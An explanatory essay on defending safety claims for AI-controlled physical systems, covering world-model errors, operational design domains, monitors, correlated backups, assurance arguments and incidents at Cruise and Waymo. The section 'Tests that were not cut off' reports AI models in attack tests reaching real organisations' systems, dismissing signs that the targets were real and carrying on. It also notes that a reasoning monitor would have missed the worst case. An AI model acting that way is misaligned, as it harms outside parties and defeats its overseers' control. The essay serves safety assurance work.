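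This is good evidence that ordinary networks can learn a mechanism if their design suits it. Liu and colleagues describe their assumptions as simple and general, but they already knew that a planet's last two positions are enough to predict the next one. Nobody knows how much of the past is needed to predict what happens on a street, where brake wear builds up over months and a crowd may come from a match that ended an hour ago.

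More recent tests directly compare the predicted and actual effects of actions. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) applied the same actions to a simulated running robot and to learned models of it, then compared the changes in the robot's speed five steps later. Three versions of one model contained usable information about the current speed, but their predictions of what an action would change had an R² between −6.33 and −3.36, worse than predicting that the action would do nothing. Five versions of another model failed less severely, with an R² between −0.005 and 0.064, and on a different task only one of three versions failed badly.

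Standard checks can miss such errors. Vakalis also examined five sizes of a released model. The largest was among the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting how actions would change the robot's state. It performed poorly when it used those predictions to plan.

Language models have had similar trouble. *ScratchWorld* (Lin, 2026) tested whether seven frontier models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could predict what would change after an action in a program written in Scratch, a visual programming language. Most of a program's state stays the same after each action, so copying the present state matched 91.4% of the values in one set of tasks. Lin therefore gave credit only for correct predictions of change. On simple artificial programs, the best score was 30.0% when the models could not see the code and 55.4% when they could. On real users' projects, all seven scored zero.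 The code fully determines the right answer, so having the correct rules was not enough for these models to work out the consequences reliably.

The most worrying result for a safety case comes from *WorldFailBench* (2026), where learned models that were right about how often a controller succeeded could still be wrong about which failures occurred, or when. They also often understated how much a change in the scene would affect success. The benchmark covers a limited set of tasks, but engineers who relied on such a model to find dangerous scenes would tend to miss some.

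### From a wrong prediction to a wrong action

A prediction error does harm only if it leads to a bad decision. *Towards Safe World Models*, a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes how errors can lead to harm through six stages: data, memory, prediction, planning, action and feedback. In its example, a robot loses track of an obstacle that is out of sight, predicts a clear path and chooses it, and then has too little time to stop.

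A planner can often choose a dangerous plan even when its model is rarely wrong. Suppose it compares 500 dangerous plans, and its model has a 1% chance of rating each one perfectly safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan looks safe is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A planner that minimizes estimated risk will choose such a plan over any whose risk is correctly estimated to be above zero.

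Wang and colleagues, whose review cites 163 works, conclude that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. They also find that it is often unclear which part of a system caused a failure, and that researchers still need measurements connecting errors in the model to harm in operation. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) found that a large share of the studies it surveyed reported only how well the model reproduced recordings and how often the final system succeeded, so readers could not tell how much the model had contributed.

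### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

A model can be calibrated and still not signal when its predictions are unreliable. Calibration means that events the model gives a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. In the traffic-light example, the vehicles caused harm on about 1.1 trips in 100,000 overall. A model that reported this figure for every trip would be perfectly calibrated. But when the lights failed, the true risk was one in a hundred, about 900 times higher than the model reported. If the lights failed more often, the overall figure would be wrong too.

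Developers can correct a model's calibration error by adjusting its forecasts to match observed outcomes, but this adjustment cannot separate trips that the model represents as identical. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* makes the same point about hidden obstacles, arguing that if the model's internal state leaves out what blocks the view or where the vehicle could escape to, scoring the risk afterwards cannot reliably recover that information.

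Another common safeguard is to train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Vakalis found that disagreement ranked errors well only near the training data. A correction meant to allow for unfamiliar situations made the ranking worse in both transfers tested. Models trained only on logs without traffic-light failures may also agree on a wrong prediction when a light fails.

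### Systems that keep experimenting

Much of this evidence concerns models that stop learning before they are used. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) argues that such models will inevitably struggle, because physical systems keep changing and the most important failures may never appear in a fixed set of training data. It calls for models that adapt to local conditions in real time. A shuttle with such a model might detect that its predictions keep failing at one bend, approach the bend slowly from different positions, and add a variable for reflections. No fixed model could do this. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out this kind of learning, because the shuttle would be intervening.

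Current AI systems have only begun to show that they can learn the right causal model by themselves. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) asked eleven frontier models to work out the laws of 22 simulated worlds by proposing experiments. The strongest model passed half of the worlds but consistently failed those that required discovering hidden structure, such as invisible particles. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task by not telling the models that there was a law to find. GPT-6 Astra discovered 16.7% of the altered laws, and the other eleven models discovered none. Their exploration records included anomalies that they never investigated. A shuttle would face the harder task, since nobody would tell it that someone had put up a mirror.

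These scores may rise quickly, and a system that revises its variables could well become safer than any system with a fixed model. But it can experiment only with what it controls. The shuttle can vary its own speed, but it can't switch off a city's traffic lights. It can also cause harm before it learns. If each pass by the mirror has a 1 in 200 chance of injuring someone, and the shuttle needs 100 passes to detect the problem, the chance of an injury before then is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

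Each revision would also affect the existing proofs. If the system replaces its variables, engineers must work out what the safety specification means in the new ones and check that the revision has not broken a part of the model that was correct. The safety case would therefore need evidence about the revision process, including how soon the system detects a change, how much harm it can do in the meantime, and how often its revisions make the model worse.

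Engineers could gather some of this evidence by secretly planting changes on a test track. If a system found all of about 300 planted changes, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of such changes, by the statistical rule of three. That figure would apply only to the kinds of change the engineers thought to plant.

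## Can engineers create and monitor the conditions a model needs?

Before the shuttle learns about mirrors, its operator could ask the resident to take the mirror down, persuade the council to ban new ones along the route, and send someone to look for them each morning. Cartwright's nomological machines behave regularly only when they are shielded, and engineers can often supply the shielding. Engineers must also check that the shielding still holds and give the system a safe fallback for when it fails.

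### Setting the limits

The operational design domain specifies the conditions that engineers have to ensure. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, define one for a self-parking car. They begin with what the car must be able to do and what each ability depends on. Detecting obstacles, for example, depends on the weather, the lighting and the angle of the sun, so these become broad categories in the domain.

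The engineers then take a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who was hidden from view, and work backwards with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the events that lead to it. These events are joined by AND if all of them have to happen and by OR if one is enough. At the bottom of the tree, the engineers attach measurable conditions, each with limits in physical units. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm per hour, and fog falls into the most severe class when visibility is below 60 m.

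In the last step, a program adjusts the limits to fit simulated drives, and someone needs to review the result. One of the published rules allows speeds above about 57 km/h in heavy rain only when the fog figure is below about 2,600. The paper's table of limits gives fog as visibility in metres. If the rule uses the same unit, it allows these speeds in thick fog but not in thin fog. That may fit the simulated drives, but an engineer who considered how fog affects a camera would reject it.

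### Hazards when nothing is broken

Low sun can blind a camera that has no fault, because its design isn't good enough for those conditions. The standard ISO 21448 covers such hazards in road vehicles. It calls the design weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition.

Under the standard, engineers describe what the vehicle should do and where, identify the hazards, and look for triggering conditions that could lead to each one. If the resulting risk is too high, they can improve the design, perhaps by adding a second kind of sensor, or narrow the domain, perhaps by ending the service an hour before sunset. They test the vehicle in known triggering conditions, search separately for unknown ones, and keep monitoring for new ones after the vehicle enters service.

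ISO 21448 therefore requires evidence that undiscovered hazardous scenarios carry acceptably little risk, rather than a complete list of everything that could go wrong. Enough driving will reveal conditions that are spread evenly over the roads. But the mirror is at one bend on one route, so a million kilometres of driving elsewhere would never reveal it.

### Drawing the limits from records

Where experts cannot write down the limits, engineers may be able to infer them from operating records. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as evidence that similar conditions also belong in the domain. Each record i gets a bell-shaped function α_i, which is 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 with distance from it. A new condition x then scores

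α(x) = 1 − Π_i (1 − α_i(x))

If two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5, and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues choose the threshold so that it excludes at most an agreed share of genuine operating conditions, for example 10%. If the engineers have examples from outside the domain, the program narrows the nearby curves until those examples score close to zero.

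They tried this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one vertical and one horizontal, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. They already knew the correct limits, so they could check the method on a million new conditions for each part. Over 99% of the conditions it accepted were within the limits, compared with 79% and 74% of all the test conditions. But at the chosen threshold, the method accepted only 59% and 46% of the conditions that were within the limits, mainly because the recorded flights didn't cover large parts of the domain.

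In another test, they deliberately excluded a region from the data. The smallest convex boundary around the remaining data still included 54.7% of the test points from that region. Their method included 4.2%, or 0.55% when given examples from the region.

Christensen and colleagues point out that their domain shows where the data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It therefore includes any unsafe condition that appears in the records. The records also need to contain the right variables. Suppose a city's driverless vehicles log their speed, position and visibility but not the state of the traffic lights. A trip through a junction where the lights are out would then score as completely familiar.

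### Passing assumptions from one part to the next

Different teams usually build a vehicle's cameras, brakes and control software, and each relies on things that only another team can secure. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component needs (A) and what it promises in return (G). Two contracts fit together if the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the next, G₁ ⇒ A₂. The shuttle might have these:

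| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Weather monitor | Its visibility sensor works | The shuttle runs only with at least 50 m of visibility |
| Cameras | At least 50 m of visibility | They report everyone in the road within 40 m |
| Brakes | Speed of at most 30 km/h, and enough grip to slow at 1 m/s² | They stop the shuttle within 35 m |

Together these leave 5 m to spare when someone is standing in the road, so the controller has about 0.6 seconds to react at 30 km/h. If the camera team also writes down that no mirror may face the road, a reader can see that no other component guarantees this, and the operator can assign someone to ensure it. If nobody thinks of mirrors, the conclusion may be false even though all the contracts fit together.

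In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed operational design domains for general AI systems too. She argued that these systems have so many possible uses that nobody could assess their risks without first limiting how they are used. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with contracts for language-model agents.

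Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms. One layer checks the plan before the robot has observed anything and rejects it if, say, it would disturb residents during rest hours. A second layer uses the sensors to decide whether the robot may act under current conditions. It blocks a room where a medical procedure is under way and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor. A third runs continuously while the robot moves and halts it when a resident steps into the corridor. If someone has moved the furniture, this layer sends the problem back up for a new plan.

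The run counts as safe only if all three guarantees hold:

P(safe) = P(G₁) × P(G₂ | G₁) × P(G₃ | G₁ and G₂)

With the illustrative figures, the probability that all three layers work is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, so about one run in seven lacks at least one guarantee. If the engineers know only how often each layer works by itself (95%, 90% and 92% of the time), they can be sure only that all three work together in at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 77% of runs. If the second layer drops to 75%, this minimum falls to 62%, and improving the other two to 99% raises it only to 73%.

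Bensalem and colleagues offer no experiments. Their claim that safety requires three layers is also partly a matter of definition, because they count a single program that makes the three checks in turn as three layers. But they are right that some checks cannot be made until more information is available, since reviewing a plan cannot establish that the corridor will be clear.

They would also prefer a guarantee that weakens in proportion when an assumption is slightly false, so that a little less grip means a slightly longer stopping distance. Under an ordinary contract, the guarantee lapses entirely. A proportional guarantee requires a measure of how far the assumption has failed. Engineers have one for grip and speed, but nobody yet has a suitable one for the meaning of an instruction.

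### What a monitor adds

A run-time monitor checks whether the assumptions hold while the system is working. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance build one by turning the fault tree for their parking car into a network of probabilities that the car updates from its sensors. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian is in the car's path, and the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 20% in fog. When the sensors report fog, the chance of an undetected pedestrian rises from 0.1% to 2%. This calculation assumes that fog doesn't change how often pedestrians are in the car's path.

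Their network also accounts for how well the training data cover the relevant situations and how much the detector's answers vary when the program randomly switches off parts of it. They showed in a driving simulator with changing weather that the monitor can produce a score during a drive, but they did not measure how often a low score came before a mistake.

The traffic-light example shows what an accurate monitor would be worth. Without one, failures of the lights raised the risk to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per trip, eleven times the certified figure. Suppose that a monitor now detects a share d of the failures, and that the vehicle responds with a fallback manoeuvre, such as pulling over, which causes harm one time in 10,000. The risk becomes

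0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × [d × 10⁻⁴ + (1 − d) × 10⁻²]

| Failures detected | Risk of harm per trip |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 99% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

A monitor that catches 99% of failures removes nearly all the extra risk, and a perfect one would do little better.

False alarms can undo this, because the fallback is a hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary trip. If the 99% monitor also raises a false alarm on one normal trip in a hundred, the risk rises to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. If it does so on one trip in ten, the risk returns to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, about the same as with no monitor. Making a monitor more sensitive can therefore increase the risk if it also causes more false alarms.

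Engineers also need evidence for the 99%. For traffic lights, they can switch some off on a test track and count how many the vehicles detect. They cannot do this for a condition that nobody has modelled, because they don't know what to stage, which sensor would register it or where to set the alarm. Suppose that an unlisted condition affects one trip in 10,000, is as dangerous as dead lights, and never sets off the monitor. It adds 10⁻⁶ to the risk, almost half of the new total of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶.

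The shuttle can catch some of these cases by comparing each predicted braking distance with the actual one. It can slow down if the errors grow, whether the cause is ice, oil or something new. This check would miss the mirror, which makes the road look empty. The road is empty on most trips, so the prediction and the outcome agree until someone is standing in the road.

### Backups that fail together

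Engineers usually make detection more reliable by adding a second, different system. Suppose a vehicle must overlook no more than one pedestrian in 100 million encounters. Testers would need 300 million encounters without a miss to show this for one detector with 95% confidence. If the vehicle has two independent detectors and brakes when either one detects a pedestrian, each can be allowed to miss one pedestrian in 10,000, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Testers could show that with the same confidence after 30,000 encounters per detector without a miss.

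This saving depends entirely on the detectors failing independently. If the second detector also misses one in a hundred of the encounters the first misses, both fail together once in a million encounters, a hundred times too often. The short tests would almost certainly not reveal this, because 30,000 encounters have only about a 3% chance of including a joint miss. Showing by testing alone that joint misses are rare enough would again take the 300 million encounters.

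The engineers therefore need a reason to believe that the detectors are independent. This is a causal claim, so they have to ask what could affect both. A camera and a laser scanner work in different ways, so only the camera fails in the dark. Thick fog hampers both, and a mirror may cause errors in both because it also reflects the laser beam. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in learned world models. If one network both predicts the future and scores the plans, both tasks can go wrong together because they share data and internal representations. The paper adds that a model's value for evaluating another system depends on how independent it is of that system.

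Shared failures destroy the value of a backup, which helps because one working part is enough. But in a chain of contracts like the care-home robot's, every layer has to work, so for given failure rates, more overlap between failures means fewer runs with a failure. If each pair of layers fails together on 2% of runs, the guaranteed minimum share of runs without a failure rises from 77% to 83%. Bensalem and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this increase, since the overlap may mean that one fault in a shared language model can make every layer fail at once.

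### A fallback that did harm

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane, which hit her at about 30 km/h. Cruise, the company that ran the taxi, later sent a state regulator an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the taxi's collision with her.

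The taxi stopped within two seconds. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without finding out more.

The software could respond with either an emergency stop or a pull-over into the outermost lane. Pulling over gets a vehicle out of traffic, which makes sense after many collisions. The software selected it because it had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. It had lost track of the pedestrian's position, and the collision detector relied on that faulty tracking. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because a lane edge was mislabelled in its map, the software did not classify it as a place to stop.

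The fallback relied on the false assumption that the vehicle had correctly detected where it was hit, and that moving was therefore safe. It depended on information from the perception system that had just failed, so it was not an independent layer of protection. More cautious classification would not have helped, because the software already treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. Exponent also found that the software's inconsistent classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to what followed.

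A different monitor stopped the car. It detected one rear wheel turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction requiring an immediate stop. Cruise's responses to malfunctions ranged from finishing the day's work to stopping quickly in the lane. The wheel check worked because it did not require the pedestrian's location, although it could have stopped the car sooner if it had reacted to a smaller mismatch.

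A domain also needs people to report what went wrong. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. But in their first meetings with regulators, staff relied on a video to show it and did not point it out. Connection problems may have kept several officials from seeing that part clearly. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

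On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. This resembles the invented example, except that Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day.

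Some of the cars also sent requests for confirmation before crossing, as Waymo had designed them to do in its early days as a precaution. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in front of junctions and others in the middle, so drivers had to swerve around the cars.

The failed assumption was about the whole fleet, and no test of a single car would have exposed it. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises requests to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting and the last in line will wait five minutes, even though each car is still doing what its designers intended. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam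 may be difficult to clear if the company treats every vehicle as independent.

The same problem affects the monitored example. The fallback's harm of 10⁻⁴ is based on one vehicle pulling over among many still moving. When the lights fail across a city, all the vehicles pull over together. If this makes the manoeuvre ten times as dangerous, the risk with the 99% monitor rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶.

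Waymo limited the disruption by suspending the service, telling the cars to park, and bringing them back to its depots in groups. It has since begun to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively. In causal-model terms, the company has added a variable that many junctions share.

### Tests that were not cut off

AI companies use closed practice environments to test how well their models can attack computer systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to outside organisations' real systems during such tests. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open.

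The shielding was the safety measure here, and nobody had checked that it was in place. A program that tried to contact an outside address before each test would probably have found the connection. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it also blames its models, which tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real and recklessly continued their task. The people who set up the tests had wrongly assumed that the environments were isolated. The instructions repeated this assumption, and the models then used it in their reasoning.

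Little contained the harm while it was happening. The test runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and, as is standard in these tests, the models ran without the safeguards that protect the released versions. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but this may have been luck, since it usually carried on when researchers re-ran it from earlier points. Anthropic found three of the incidents afterwards by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. That search missed some tests with internet access, and the fourth incident was later found among them. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

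The company then tested its monitors on the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case. It would have relied on the model's assumption that nothing was real instead of checking it, so it would not have worked as a second line of defence.

### Domains that have held

Engineered limits often hold. Waymo's taxis have built a strong safety record in cities where nobody had listed everything that could happen, so such a service can be safe in these cities without a complete list. The company selects and maps its areas, monitors its cars and can withdraw them, so the record is evidence for this whole arrangement, not for the driving software alone.

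Mileage is weaker evidence about a part of the system that is rarely used. The crash of October 2023 caused the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's vehicles. During those miles, the cars rarely, if ever, had to respond to a person underneath them.

Operators can widen a domain gradually by adding one condition at a time and collecting evidence before adding the next. At dusk, for example, the shuttle's brakes will work as before, but its cameras may not, and pedestrians may behave differently. If the operator wants to add dusk service, it is safer to begin with an attendant on board and a lower speed limit, and to count near misses, because injury counts would reveal a problem only after someone had been hurt.

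Fleet size is also a condition. One person can handle ten shuttles that occasionally need help, but a good record with ten is no evidence of what happens when a thousand need help at once. An operator who plans to grow could stage a power cut for the whole fleet on a quiet night and see how long the queue of requests gets.

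## Which safety claims can still be defended?

After fencing off part of the route, fitting monitors and staging its power cut, the shuttle's operator would still have to decide what to claim. A safety case could include both "the shuttle is safe" and "the shuttle injured nobody in its first 200,000 trips", but the first claim depends far more on the engineers' model. The table below sorts eight kinds of claim by the assumptions they require.

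| Claim | Required assumptions | Suitable evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in all circumstances | The engineers have covered every circumstance | None, in an open environment | One harmful circumstance that nobody covered |
| Safe according to a stated model | The proof has no mistakes; for the real bus, the model is also adequate | A computer-checked proof | A mistake in the proof; for the real bus, a missing cause |
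| Safe within a monitored domain | The model is adequate inside the domain, the monitor detects departures, and the fallback is safe | Hazard analysis, staged departures, tests of the fallback | A departure that no sensor registers, or a fallback that fails along with the sensors |
| A component meets its specification | The part in service is like the part on the test bench | Proofs, bench tests, inspections | Wear or a bad batch |
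| A physical limit caps the harm | Harm can come only through the limited quantity, and the limit holds | Conservation laws, tests of the governor or barrier | Energy from another source, or another kind of harm |
| The system lacks a dangerous ability | The tests brought out everything the system can do | Determined attempts to make it succeed, with good tools | One success, perhaps with a new tool or technique |
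| No worse than a stated baseline | Both faced the same conditions, and the baseline is acceptable | A randomised comparison | Different conditions, or a harm that nobody compared |
| Observed harm below a rate over a stated exposure | The records are complete | Audited records of harm and distance | Unrecorded harm; for a forecast, changed conditions |

### Claims that depend on a model of the street

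Nobody can defend the claim that the shuttle is safe in all circumstances, because the evidence would have to cover influences that nobody has listed. Other unconditional claims can sometimes be defended. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example that an implementation is correct with respect to its specification. Engineers can sometimes prove this about a program because the specification defines what counts as correct, but a street has no such specification.

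A claim that a system is safe according to a model is easier to defend, but passengers learn very little from it. The engineers proved that, in their model, the speed cap keeps collisions at or below 2.8 per 10,000 trips. Repeating that figure in a press release without mentioning the model is misleading. The proof belongs in a safety case as one step, alongside a separate claim that the model is adequate, which needs its own evidence.

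The most useful claim the operator can make in advance is that the shuttle is safe within a monitored domain. This claim depends heavily on a causal model, which engineers use to choose the domain's limits and decide what to monitor. It also needs an allowance for conditions the monitor misses, and evidence that the fallback works when the sensors have failed, which Cruise's fallback did not. The operator could make a good case on a fenced campus, where staff can inspect most of the relevant conditions each morning. On a city street, the allowance for unknown conditions would be larger and much harder to justify.

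### Claims that need no model of the street

The brake supplier can show that its brakes stop the shuttle from 30 km/h within 7 m on dry tarmac. This requires a model of the brakes but not of pedestrians. However, meeting a specification is different from being safe. Khlaaf illustrates the difference with two requirements for an automated car. One is that the car gets into the correct lane for its next turn. The other is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve at more than 2 m/s². A car could always meet the first requirement and still cause frequent crashes.

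A physical limit, such as the one the speed governor sets, comes closer to safety because it can guard against harm from causes that nobody has named. The operator can defend a claim about it if the claim states which harms the limit covers.

Claims that a system lacks a dangerous ability also avoid the need to predict the outside world. If an AI model can't break into computers, a developer doesn't need to predict which computers it would attack. But the evidence for such a claim is failed attempts, which can't rule out a low success rate. A model that fails 300 independent attempts probably succeeds less than 1% of the time. If its true success rate is 0.5%, someone who tries 1,000 times can expect five successes. The claim also goes out of date as models and tools improve. After the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real organisations during tests, a developer could hardly claim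 that those models lack this ability. Such claims can still be defended for weaker systems and for abilities that current models clearly lack.

A comparison with a baseline does not require a model of what causes collisions. The operator could toss a coin each morning to decide whether the automated shuttle or a human driver serves the route. Over many days, both would encounter fog, ice and football crowds about equally often. The only causal assumption is that the toss affects injuries solely through the choice of driver.

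Comparisons need a lot of data, however. If each side has ten injuries in a million trips, the shuttle's true rate could still be about twice the human rate, at 95% confidence. With a hundred injuries each, it could be about 1.26 times as high. The operator must also show that the human rate is acceptable and that the shuttle doesn't cause a new harm that the comparison leaves out.

The claim that the shuttle injured nobody in 200,000 trips needs only complete records. By the rule of three, it also suggests an underlying rate below 1.5 injuries per 100,000 trips, as long as the trips were independent and the conditions stayed the same. To use that figure for next year, the engineers need a reason to think the conditions will continue, so they again have to ask what affects the injury rate. All five of these claims can be defended without a causal model of the street, but only if they are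 limited to the machine or period tested.

### Writing doubts into the case

A safety case can include doubts about its own model. Assurance 2.0 is a systematic way to do this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) developed it in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls and nuclear plants. The argument is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, and at each step the lower claims must together prove the one above them.

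Each step in the argument can have a side-claim that states when the step is valid. If engineers split "the shuttle is acceptably safe" into one claim per hazard, the side-claim is that they have identified all the hazards and considered them singly and in combination. To support such a side-claim, Bloomfield and Rushby would accept evidence that the engineers diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. The list of hazards could still be incomplete, even if the engineers looked carefully. On an open road, most of the doubt about the causal model should be about this side-claim.

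Anyone who doubts part of the argument can attach a defeater to it, such as "a mirror at the bend could make the road look empty". The challenged claim counts as unsupported until someone investigates the defeater. If the engineers confirm the problem, they have to change the argument or the shuttle. If they refute the defeater, they can leave it in the file so that the next reviewer doesn't raise it again. They can also accept the defeater as a residual doubt if they show that the risk is negligible.

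When a lower claim fails, the claim above it loses its support but is not necessarily false. If the brakes turn out to be weaker than claimed, the shuttle may still be safe because it travels at walking pace, but the engineers need a new argument that it is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby require a finished argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that the engineers are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. They call this very demanding, and they assume a near-complete understanding of how the system works and what its hazards are. The shuttle's engineers might reach that standard for the brakes. For the street, they would have to be confident that even doubts nobody has raised yet would not change the decision. They would do better to make a more modest top claim than to pretend to meet the standard.

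### What a piece of evidence can show

Assurance 2.0 also separates what someone measured from what they conclude. In the Second World War, American analysts counted bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from missions. They found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the engines needed the armour, even though the fuselage had more holes, because aircraft hit in the engines had mostly not come back to be counted. The measurements were fine, but to draw the right conclusion from them he had to think about what brings an aircraft down.

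To judge how much a result supports a claim, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several measures. One comes from the wartime codebreakers Good and Turing:

weight of evidence = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here E is the evidence and C the claim. Evidence carries weight only if it would be much less likely were the claim false.

Let C be the claim that the city's driverless vehicles cope when traffic lights go out, so that their overall risk of causing harm is 10⁻⁶ per trip instead of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Because lights so rarely fail, a run of 10,000 ordinary trips without harm is only 1.1 times as likely if C is true as if it is false. Suppose testers then stage 300 trips with the lights off. Vehicles that cause harm on one such trip in a hundred would have a 5% chance of completing all 300 without harm, while vehicles that cope would almost certainly do so. A harmless result is about 20 times as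 likely if C is true. But the testers would know to switch off the lights only if they had already thought of that failure.

### Starting small and keeping a second line of argument

Doubt about the whole argument also affects how much testing can achieve. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n. Prior confidence helps enormously. Suppose engineers are already 95% sure that the system has no critical fault, and let x be the probability that a faulty system would survive the first n hours. If faulty systems fail at a constant rate, the probability of surviving the next 10n hours is

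(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

This never falls below about 96%, whatever x is. Bloomfield and Rushby use this kind of reasoning to explain how regulators can certify an airliner without testing it for 115,000 years. On the first day, regulators need assurance only for the first few aircraft and the first few months, and they can extend it as experience accumulates.

The shuttle's operator can do the same by starting with a few shuttles on one route. But the 95% has to come from the safety case. The formula also covers only faults that could have shown up from the beginning, so it gives no assurance about a mirror that someone puts up in the fifth year.

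Another protection is a weaker claim that would still hold if the main one failed. Strigini (2025) recommends such backup arguments for limiting the risk early in service, before there is much operating experience. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure that the risk is at most 10⁻⁶ per trip. They are also 99% sure that, if they are wrong about this, it is at most 10⁻⁴, perhaps because of the speed governor. In the worst case the risk is then about

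0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × (0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 10⁻⁴

Without the backup, the bound would be about 0.01, a hundred times higher. The backup can be crude because it only has to remain true when the detailed model is wrong.

### A test result that shrinks

Doubts about test data can turn a pass into a fail. Suppose the shuttle's pedestrian detector passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests. Its recall, the share of pedestrians it detects, is 99.5%, above the target of 98%. But some of the labels may be wrong, and the test data may not represent real conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) proposes a method that combines opinions about the system with opinions about the evidence to judge how much confidence such a result deserves.

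The method uses subjective logic, which keeps uncertainty separate from belief. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give the formulas. With r passes and s failures,

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always add up to 1. An assessor who trusts the data to degree t, between 0 and 1, multiplies belief and disbelief by t and adds the remainder to uncertainty. The final estimate counts half of the uncertainty as success.

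Suppose an assessor has 99% trust in the 40,000 tests. Belief becomes 0.985, disbelief 0.005 and uncertainty 0.010, so the estimate is 99.0%. An uncertainty of 0.010 is what only about 200 perfectly trusted tests would give, so the 95% interval becomes much wider and its lower end drops to about 97.2%, which is below the target. With this method, another 40,000 tests of the same kind would barely narrow the interval. The developers would have to check the labels or collect data from conditions they had missed.

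Herd and Burton tried the method on a network they had trained to recognise German traffic signs. It found 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. After they allowed for the small sample and for errors in the network's confidence scores, they recommended assuming no more than 94%. The range widened quickly when they also allowed for gaps in the data's coverage of driving conditions. They would measure that coverage by counting combinations of listed conditions, such as rain at night on a wet road, so a condition missing from the list would not lower the coverage score.

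### Can a confidence figure mislead?

The 97.2% in the shuttle engineers' file depends on what "99% trust" means, even though it would look like a measurement. If it means that up to 1% of the labels are wrong, at worst 400 of the passes were really failures. Recall would then be 98.5%, with a lower bound of about 98.4% after sampling error. If it means a 1% chance that the whole data set is worthless, that chance is too small to move the lower end of the 95% interval, which stays at about 99.4%. The detector meets the 98% target on both readings but misses it under subjective logic. Herd and Burton themselves say research is still needed on how well their distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

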